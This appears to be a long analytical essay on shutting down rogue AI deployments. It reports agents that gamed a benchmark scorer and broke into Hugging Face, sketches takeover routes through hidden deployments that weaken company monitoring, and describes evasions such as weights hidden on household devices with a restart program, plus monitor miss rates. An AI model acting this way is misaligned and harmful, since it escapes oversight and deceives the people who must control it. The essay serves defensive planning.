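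Infiltration is different because the system stays inside an organisation and uses the access it has there. It doesn't have to find GPUs, earn the money to rent them or pass an identity check, because the organisation already supplies what it needs. Its position has little redundancy, and the organisation could probably shut it down within a day of finding out. But an AI system that could not survive a week outside might still do serious harm with the access its developer has given it.

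According to METR's *June 2026 progress report*, METR found in May 2026 that the agents in use inside AI companies in February and March could plausibly have started a small *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also found that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR expected rogue deployments to become more robust as capabilities advanced, so these findings are a poor guide to what agents could do by the end of the year.

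### How near the Hugging Face incident came to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, who co-led METR's investigation of the incident, published her own assessment, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, in August. She wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier (Cotra, 2026).

In a typical earlier case, a single agent edited a test so that its work would pass, or read an answer file it was not supposed to see. In July, over a thousand agents worked on shared projects that outlasted many of them. They had already found a way to get the answer to any task in the benchmark, but they believed that the automatic scorer would check how they got the answers. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were therefore looking for information about the scorer. Some agents risked failing their own tasks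 so that the group could learn something, and several of these ended their runs early.

Cotra's figure compares how many agents take part, how well they cooperate, how ambitious and long-term their plans are, and how much they deceive. It is not a probability. She thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to try hard to set up a lasting hidden deployment inside an AI company. She expects the best agents to be capable of this within six months.

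The hidden agents could then bring newer models into the group and weaken the company's monitoring. The newer models could further protect and expand the deployment. As the company handed over more of its work, the group might come to control the company and its future AI systems. If governments and armed forces depended on those systems by then, the group might be able to seize power by force.

On this route, the mutually reinforcing holdings are the agents themselves and their control of the monitoring, rather than bank accounts and rented servers. Control of the monitoring protects the agents, and more agents can take control of more of the monitoring. The company keeps paying for the computers throughout. If Cotra is right, the most worrying position is one that humans willingly supply, and a sweep of outside accounts would not affect it.

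One reader asked how a takeover would happen. They listed possibilities such as advanced nanotechnology, a sudden robot coup, and biological or nuclear threats, and doubted that most of these would be available in the next six months. Another replied that, as they understood Cotra, the six months applied only to the hidden deployment. This answers the objection about timing, but the later steps still have no dates, and Cotra does not say how the agents would seize power at the end.

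In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue more broadly against treating rogue agents as inherently catastrophic. They recommend identifying particular risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and defending against each. Such defences would make it harder for a surviving system to gain power, even if nobody found all of its copies.

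Kapoor and Narayanan also see the incidents as evidence that problems become visible early. The agents were bad at hiding their traces, and their behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher quoted by Ortutay, likewise blames negligence rather than an extremely capable AI.

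Cotra argues in her post that the agents' clumsiness in leaving traces is weak evidence about agents that try to hide from human investigators, because these agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people. She thinks they could easily have been more careful, which is plausible, but nobody has shown that they would have succeeded in hiding.

Blaming a failure on negligence is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a control method that would have worked doesn't protect anyone if companies don't use it. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

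The 50% figure is hard to defend because there is no agreed scale for measuring progress toward a takeover. The incident shows a big change in what agents attempt, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they could keep what they gained, and OpenAI did end the runs.

### If one copy could rebuild everything

Many people expect AI to become so capable that its holdings hardly matter. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that AI will start to improve itself, producing models capable enough to make any calculation about what AI cannot do irrelevant. If so, there would be no point in counting a system's servers, because a single surviving copy could earn, steal or invent everything it had lost.

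In the model used earlier, greater capability raises the reproduction number. In the simplest version of the model, the chance that a surviving holding and everything rebuilt from it all eventually die out is one divided by the reproduction number.

| Reproduction number | Chance that one survivor's line eventually dies out | Survivors needed for at least a 90% chance of lasting recovery |
|---|---|---|
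| 1.25 | 80% | 11 |
| 2 | 50% | 4 |
| 10 | 10% | 1 |

Capability can therefore reduce the number of survivors the system needs from eleven to one, but not to zero, because even a very capable model can't act if no copy of it is running. A sweep that misses two or three holdings would probably be good enough against the weakest system in the table but would almost certainly fail against the strongest.

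One running copy of a very large model is also a substantial holding, because it occupies dozens of datacentre GPUs that belong to somebody. If the owner switches them off after an hour, the system has had only that hour to act. A more skilled system could do more in that time, perhaps even move to other machines, but it would still need to find machines that could run it.

A sufficiently capable system might create holdings of a new kind. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra imagines superintelligent systems directing humans and robots in laboratory research until they produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. No bank or cloud company could take these machines away. Lee thinks a smart enough AI would probably find something of the sort, but it might take decades. He points out that engineers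 can build airplanes but are nowhere near building a bird that flies as efficiently as a real one and lands on a branch.

Even in Cotra's scenario, the system needs a laboratory, supplies and workers until the first such machine exists. Humans can take all of these away if they know what the laboratory is for. A very capable AI system would reach the point of no return sooner and with fewer holdings, but those holdings would still matter for a time before that point.

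### If every position depends on human labour

The opposite argument is that no position is irreversible while AI needs people. Humans run its chip factories, repair its machines and keep the power on, so they could stop any AI system by refusing to do this work.

Cotra uses the term *self-sufficient AI* for systems that no longer have this dependence. With robots, mines, power stations and chip factories, they could keep increasing their numbers even if every human died. She thinks such systems will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that they never exist.

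They disagree mainly about robots and practical knowledge. Lee doubts that today's robots come close to human hands, and he thinks a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor would be useless for most jobs. Six years before the conversation, he saw delivery robots working well on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still aren't. He also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because so much of what the workers know is not written down.

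Cotra thinks the main problem with robots is their brains, which are improving quickly. Companies would also profit from training AI on what factory workers know. If AI systems become better at learning in general, they could work out the rest by reading textbooks and experimenting, even if they did it badly at first.

Losing some supplies would stop an AI system much sooner than losing others. A server stops as soon as it loses power, but chips last for years. If 10% of a system's GPUs failed each year and it could not replace them, it would still have about half of them after six and a half years and a tenth after 22. Stopping the supply of new chips would therefore limit the system's growth long before it threatened its survival. A small system might be unaffected, because it could buy used chips.

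Cutting off electricity would work faster, but if nobody knows which building contains the hidden servers, it would also mean cutting off nearby homes and hospitals. As long as AI physically depends on people, some measure would work, but people may not be willing to use it. The point of no return therefore depends on how much harm they would accept. AI would have to be self-sufficient for its position to be irreversible no matter how much harm people accepted.

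An AI system could also govern people while depending on them, as human rulers do. Cotra describes self-sufficiency as a requirement for killing everyone, which is much harder than taking control. Cotra and Lee agree that an AI system might in theory run a society by giving instructions to people who wear cameras and earpieces, long before robots could do everything. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before then, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

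Cotra and Lee differ on how many people the system would need. Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand could be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee expects it to take tens of millions, because so many jobs have to be done in particular places. If the system needs a resource from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there to do the 1% of the work that the robots cannot do.

The number of workers affects how much protection the dependence gives. An AI system could pay or threaten a few thousand workers fairly easily. Tens of millions would be much harder to control, but they would also find it much harder to agree to stop work together, and stopping would cut off their own electricity and supplies as well as the system's.

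## What this means for planning a shutdown

If an AI system can rebuild its position from whatever humans leave behind, people should judge a shutdown plan by what it would leave rather than by how much it would seize. Several planning rules follow, though each has drawbacks and some conflict with one another.

### Rules for a sweep

Humans should seize holdings and also block *conversions*, the steps by which one holding obtains another. A block also affects holdings that investigators have not found and so cannot seize. If cloud companies stop renting servers without an identity check, a hidden server may keep earning money, but the AI can't use that money to rent more. Companies can also restrict the agents they run themselves. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests limiting how many copies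 of an agent can run and how much they can spend in total.

Blocking conversions inconveniences many honest people. Suppose one in 100,000 new cloud customers is acting for a rogue system, and a check stops 90% of those customers but also 1% of everyone else. Out of a million new customers, the check would stop nine acting for the system and about 10,000 honest ones. A cloud company might accept that for a week but probably wouldn't for a year.

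If there is time, investigators should find out what the system holds before they revoke any of it. Freezing an account may alert the system, which can then move whatever the investigators have not found. But while they look, the system keeps growing and may do harm.

Whoever shuts the system down should revoke all its holdings at once, across all owners and countries, so that it cannot use one to replace another. They should also include anything outside the system that might restore it, as TrickBot did for Emotet. This is hard to organise. If 20 banks, cloud companies and police forces each have a 95% chance of acting within the agreed hour, the chance that all of them do is only about 36%. The shutdown also has to wait for the slowest court, and every organisation that joins could leak the plan.

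The search has to continue afterwards. Gruetzemacher divides a response into containment, which stops a system from operating freely, and threat neutralisation, which removes it. If people lift containment before neutralising the threat, they are roughly back where they started.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI system splits its weights among many household devices before people contain it, and leaves behind a small program that follows the news. When the news suggests that people are relaxing the emergency measures, the program loads the weights and starts the system with a prompt the system wrote in advance. The new copy might run very slowly, but it would have information about the failed attempt. The program that restarts the system is ordinary software, and investigators might not recognise it as a holding.

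Gruetzemacher therefore suggests that datacentres restart in a "safe mode" for checks before they return to normal. Businesses that depend on them would have to wait, and the damage from the containment measures would grow for as long as the search went on.

Finally, governments and companies need legal authority and contacts before an incident. Reid and colleagues point out that most of the parts needed to halt AI agents across many companies' platforms already exist. Financial markets can halt trading, software registries can withdraw a bad release, and computer emergency teams coordinate responses to hacking. But nobody has combined these parts, and no standards body has brought the operators together to try. It is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted service for everybody. Exercises can expose such gaps cheaply. RAND ran its simulated committee meeting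 on rogue AI agents four times. The main risk of preparation is that somebody could misuse the emergency powers it creates.

### How long to keep looking

The advice to look first conflicts with the need to act before the position grows. Suppose an AI system has 100 holdings, which double every three days. Investigators are missing half of them, and they halve the share they miss every *h* days. If they wait *t* days and then sweep, they miss this many:

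number missed = 100 × 2^(t/3) × 0.5 × 2^(−t/h) = 50 × 2^(t/3 − t/h)

Waiting helps only if *h* is below three, because the share they miss then shrinks faster than the position grows.

| Days of waiting | Total holdings | Missed if h = 2 | Missed if h = 3 | Missed if h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 6 | 400 | 25 | 50 | 87 |
| 12 | 1,600 | 12 | 50 | 152 |
| 24 | 25,600 | 3 | 50 | 459 |

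Slow investigators could easily misjudge their progress. If *h* is five, the share of holdings they have found rises from 50% to about 91% in twelve days, but the number they have missed triples, so the sweep becomes less likely to work.

Even fast investigators cannot wait for near certainty. Suppose each missed holding has an 80% chance of dying out, as in the earlier example of ten survivors. To have a 90% chance of ending the whole position, investigators would have to reduce the average number of missed holdings to about one-half. If *h* is two, reaching that average takes about 40 days, and by then the system has around a million holdings.

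The harm done while waiting is another reason to stop early, because each day of waiting allows more harm than the one before and reduces the number of holdings missed by less. If *h* is two, the first day of waiting reduces that number from 50 to about 45, but the system keeps roughly 100 holdings for a day longer. The thirteenth day reduces it from about 12 to 11, but the system keeps more than 1,600 holdings for that extra day.

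The system may also notice the investigation. Suppose it would then move its holdings, so that a sweep on day 12 would miss 800 of the 1,600. On average, waiting until day 12 would then leave fewer holdings in place than sweeping immediately only if the chance that the system notices is below about 5%. It is hard to keep the chance that low when the system watches its accounts closely.

In practice *h* will probably lengthen as the search goes on, because investigators find the easy holdings first. They can compensate by slowing the system's growth. If banks and cloud companies obstruct enough conversions that holdings double only every six days, waiting twelve days reduces the number missed from 50 to about 38, even when *h* is five. The obstruction would have to look like ordinary delay, such as a longer wait for a new account, or it would reveal the investigation.

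All this assumes investigators get only one good sweep. If they could remove half of what remained every two days, and the system learned nothing from each attempt, they should start at once, because the position would shrink by about a fifth each time. The case for waiting therefore depends on how much the system would learn from the first attempt, which nobody has measured.

### How this differs from evicting a hacker

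The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes guidance for organisations that find an intruder on their computers. Gruetzemacher summarises the steps as preparation, then detection and analysis, then containment, eradication and recovery, and finally a review of what happened.

The planning rules follow much the same order. Investigators examine the situation before they act, and remove the threat before they restore normal service. OpenAI's experience in July shows why the order matters, since agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuilt server starting up.

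Removing a rogue AI system differs from evicting a hacker mainly in ownership. An organisation evicting a hacker can search its own network, disconnect it and decide how much disruption to accept. Nobody has that authority over all the places where a rogue system has holdings. The organisation's job also ends once the hacker is off its network, even if the hacker then attacks somebody else. People removing an AI system have to remove it everywhere, so they also have to stop it from earning money and renting servers elsewhere, which most hacked companies could not do.

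Gruetzemacher's framework covers what happens after people have detected and verified an incident, and leaves detection and verification to future work. During those steps, investigators have to decide how long to wait, so the framework offers little help with the timing problem.

### Automatic halts and deliberate escalation

Gruetzemacher recommends different measures for accidents and for deliberate resistance. In an accident, many AI systems might react to one another too fast for people to follow. Automatic circuit breakers can then disconnect them, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall sharply, and people can reconnect them once they understand the problem. If a system is working against people, they should escalate in steps, with each step approved at a more senior level than the last. They should also keep each measure in force until they have verified that the threat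 is gone, because the system could otherwise wait for a quick reset.

Responders would have to know which kind of incident they faced, and Gruetzemacher accepts that the framework does not explain how to tell. The Hugging Face incident would have been hard to classify. The agents' break-ins look adversarial, but the agents were targeting an automatic scorer and had no plan to resist people.

Responders may also have no moderate step between isolating one datacentre and disrupting a network. Gruetzemacher expects that an incident too big for one datacentre will usually involve far more than two or three, since the system will probably have spread widely or consist of many agents. Both measures work only on infrastructure that the authorities can identify and control, so a system that had moved to household devices could escape them.

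### Measures with worldwide reach

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers whether the United States, acting alone and at short notice, could use electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown or specialised AI tools against an AI system that had spread around the world. It finds none of these options reliable.

A nuclear warhead that explodes in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires on the ground. At full strength it could put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and destroy the electronics attached to it. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large datacentres may be especially well shielded. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 warheads.

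The pulses could wreck power grids while leaving shielded computers and backups intact. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer argues that a pulse makes sense only if it would harm the AI system's plans more than people's ability to respond, and doubts that anyone could be confident it would.

An internet shutdown would aim to stop the system from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to attempt one.

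| Method | What the United States would have to control | How an AI system might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Have the largest network operators withdraw the routes that direct traffic | Nearly all of those operators, most of them probably foreign | Set up routes through smaller or private networks |
| Shut down the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses | 12 operators, nine with headquarters in the United States | Use the numerical addresses directly |
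| Disconnect the main exchange points and undersea cables | The 10–20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables, to stop most traffic | Use satellites, private links and connections within countries |

Shutting down the root servers might hinder the defenders more than the AI system, because people rely on website names much more than software does. Most name lookups would continue for about a day, since other computers keep copies of the records, and the system could prepare by saving the addresses it needed. The root servers look like the easiest target because so few organisations run them, and three of those are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan.

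Any of the three would disrupt banks, emergency services, industrial controls and military operations. It would only contain the system, and people would have to organise the search for the remaining copies without the internet. A shutdown slows the system's growth but lengthens *h*, because investigators in different countries can no longer easily compare their lists.

The AI tools would be more selective. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would hack into as many machines as possible, rewrite themselves to suit each one, and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would instead look for copies of the system and delete them. Its makers could run it on whole datacentres, while the rogue system would have to use whatever machines it could find. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other options but highly speculative.

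Vermin that spread well enough to starve a rogue system would themselves be hard to remove. Their makers could include a kill switch, but the rogue system might find and use it. To defeat a rogue system, a hunter might need so much independence that people could not be sure of controlling it. Gruetzemacher would use these tools mainly for neutralisation, after other measures had contained the rogue system, because they would not immediately cut off its power or network connections.

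These results are discouraging partly because Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular datacentres, and measures that countries would need a long time to agree on. Vermeer concludes that coordination before a crisis could make many fast local and national responses possible, and that these would do less damage than one country acting on the whole world.

### Kill switches now in development

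In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* surveyed the more modest switches that companies are building. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI added an AI monitor that reads agents' reasoning and alerts staff to anything dangerous. The staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI ultimately wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown. It says the new monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

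Making a pause the default is an improvement, since an agent no longer keeps running just because nobody has decided whether to stop it. But staff can still misjudge what they see, as OpenAI's staff did in June when an alert led them to the agents' message board. Half an hour is also about as long as the fastest copies took in Palisade's replication experiments. The switch works only on agents running on OpenAI's own computers, so it has to stop them before they obtain anything elsewhere.

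Anthropic has concentrated on testing whether monitors can notice sabotage at all. For a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. If each run had an independent 50% chance of catching an attack, only about one attack in a thousand would have escaped all ten. The misses were far from independent, so running the same monitor more often would do little to catch those 20, though a different kind of monitor might catch them. The attacks were specially designed, so the monitoring might catch ordinary misbehaviour more often.

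MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, an agent or everything on a customer's account. The switch then blocks the credentials the agent needs. This comes close to the rule about conversions, because an agent without working credentials cannot turn one holding into another. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But the switch could not cancel a server the agent had rented elsewhere, and halting a whole account would stop all the work the customer had given to agents.

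In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill was still in committee in late November, though Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). A company that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

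The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year from offering them to others. It excludes incidents during structured testing. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, because the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill also would not cover a rogue system built on a small open-weight model, and nobody would be able to obey the order.

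Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. If holdings doubled every three days, they could grow 32-fold in that time. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a separate bill that would require reports to the Commerce Department within seven days, long enough for a fivefold increase at that rate. The department would then have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents. These deadlines are reasonable for learning from incidents but too slow for a sweep.

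### Holdings that expire

All these switches require somebody to send an order to the right place. Another approach is to make holdings stop working unless somebody renews them. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid operating licence. Investigators could shut down a hidden server full of such chips without finding it, by ensuring that nobody renewed its licence.

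Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. The countries with access to advanced chips would also have to coordinate to include it in all of them. It would not affect chips already in use, or gaming cards if the rule covered only advanced AI chips. A rogue system could run small models on those. Whoever issued the licences could also switch off large parts of the AI industry, by mistake or on purpose.

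Gruetzemacher suggests a similar safeguard for robots, whose hardware would require regular cryptographic permission from computers that humans control. On agents' online identities, Reid and colleagues note that decentralised systems already use credentials that expire quickly, because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check a credential that it has been revoked. This works badly for agents that run for months, since they have to keep renewing, but the need to renew also makes expiry useful against a rogue system, which can fail to get a renewal.

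### Holdings that people hand over

A dangerous system might also get much of what it needs from people who grant it willingly. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *state of vulnerability* for a situation in which AI systems have, or could get by themselves, enough access, resources and abilities that misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could trigger a loss of control.

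Humans can enter this state before the point of no return, while they may still be able to undo everything. It covers a system's capability to obtain more as well as its current holdings. Companies and governments gain from giving AI more important work, so Stix and colleagues at the safety lab Apollo Research think society will probably reach this state unless people manage these pressures carefully. They think a threat would then be highly likely to arise eventually. Even a 2% annual risk adds up to about a 64% chance of at least one threat in 50 years.

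They recommend holding the state in "perennial suspension", with emergency plans that are easy to carry out, testing before deployment and constant monitoring. They also advise giving each agent only the access its task requires, after considering everything else that the access would allow. An agent that books travel may need a payment card, for example, but not one that can also rent servers. This leaves fewer holdings to revoke later. The drawback is that agents become less useful and people have to approve more of what they do. Limiting what is granted also does not protect against holdings that a system steals.

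Stix and colleagues score loss-of-control scenarios separately on severity (how many people they affect and how badly) and persistence (how hard they are to stop). Separate scores are useful for planning because a rogue system that nobody can remove but that does little harm would score high on persistence and low on severity, and would not justify measures that do great harm themselves.

### Self-replication as a release test

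Under their safety frameworks, AI companies mostly assess what a model can do before they release it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI stopped treating self-replication as an ability that calls for safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first listed it among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards called ASL-3. Version 2.0, in 2024, made it a "checkpoint" that did not require those safeguards, and version 3.0, in 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. In 2025, OpenAI moved it from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework to a research category, so it no longer delays a release.

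The paper does not give the companies' reasons. One argument for the change is that copying does little damage by itself, so a developer might do better to set thresholds for abilities that cause harm directly. But if copies are hard to remove, replication makes other harms harder to stop. The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic dropped the threshold from its policy at about the time Claude models began to do well in Palisade's tests.

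Restoring the old threshold would solve only part of the problem, because a test of one ability in one model can miss a dangerous combination. Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored zero on a strict test of copying itself because it had no access to its own weights, yet it was the best of the models Palisade tested at installing another model. Similarly, an agent that is good at earning money and one that is good at breaking into servers might be able to replicate together, though neither could alone. Reid and colleagues cite a warning that groups of specialised agents could acquire a dangerous joint capability even if no single agent had crossed a threshold.

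A model can also hide what it can do. Reid and colleagues explain that one success proves an ability exists, but repeated failures do not prove it is absent if the agent has a reason to fail. A test before release also cannot measure what an agent will acquire later. A model might have no money when it is tested but control accounts at six banks a year later, through helpers who trust it.

A replication test is still useful for estimating how quickly copies might spread. But to detect a dangerous position, people would have to track what running agents hold and how those holdings are connected. METR's assessment of whether agents inside AI companies could start and sustain a rogue deployment comes closer, because it considered how the companies would respond. Tracking agents and their holdings is much harder outside a single company. Reid and colleagues describe proposals to map which agents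 influence which others and look for concentrations of capability, but nobody has built the infrastructure to do this across the open internet.

### False alarms, abuse and overreaction

Officials who order a shutdown may be wrong about the threat. How many false alarms people should tolerate depends on what each one costs. A measure is worth ordering if

chance the threat is real × chance the measure works × harm it would prevent > harm it would cause

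Suppose there is a 20% chance that the threat is real and a 50% chance that the measure works. Shutting down a cloud region at a cost of $10 billion is worthwhile only if success would prevent more than $100 billion of harm. At the same odds, pausing a test at a cost of $10,000 is worthwhile if success would prevent more than $100,000 of harm. OpenAI can therefore let a monitor pause its own agents even if many of the pauses prove unnecessary, while Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for shutting down power and other critical infrastructure.

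Gruetzemacher proposes that authorities take a drastic measure once the damage from an incident exceeds roughly what the measure would cause. That is a poor trigger for a position that grows exponentially, because most of the harm still lies ahead when the damage so far is small. The trigger can also be too permissive, since past harm does not make the measure more likely to work.

False alarms also make people less willing to act the next time. Stix and colleagues worry that without a clear definition of loss of control, officials will "cry wolf" over lesser incidents and the public will come to see the threat as speculative. Clear grades of severity would help, and so would starting with measures that cause little disruption and can be reversed.

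Emergency powers also invite abuse. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult other officials but would not need their agreement. A government could threaten to shut down a company that had displeased it, or favour that company's competitors. Requiring more people to agree would make abuse harder, but it would also slow down a sweep, and the AI's position could double during a three-day delay.

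Attackers could target the circuit breakers used for a shutdown. Gruetzemacher wants these breakers to disconnect systems by default if somebody tampers with the breakers, so that a rogue AI cannot protect itself by disabling them. But then anyone who can damage a breaker, including criminals and hostile governments, can cause an outage. The more hospitals and power companies depend on the systems a breaker disconnects, the more an attacker gains from tripping it.

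Preparing drastic measures might deter an AI system from attempting a takeover. Gruetzemacher argues that a system considering one would be less confident of success if people could credibly shut down the infrastructure it needed and cope with the consequences. Gruetzemacher also warns that a system expecting its developer to replace it soon might take large risks anyway. Such a system would also lose everything by waiting, so a credible threat of shutdown would give it little reason to hold back.
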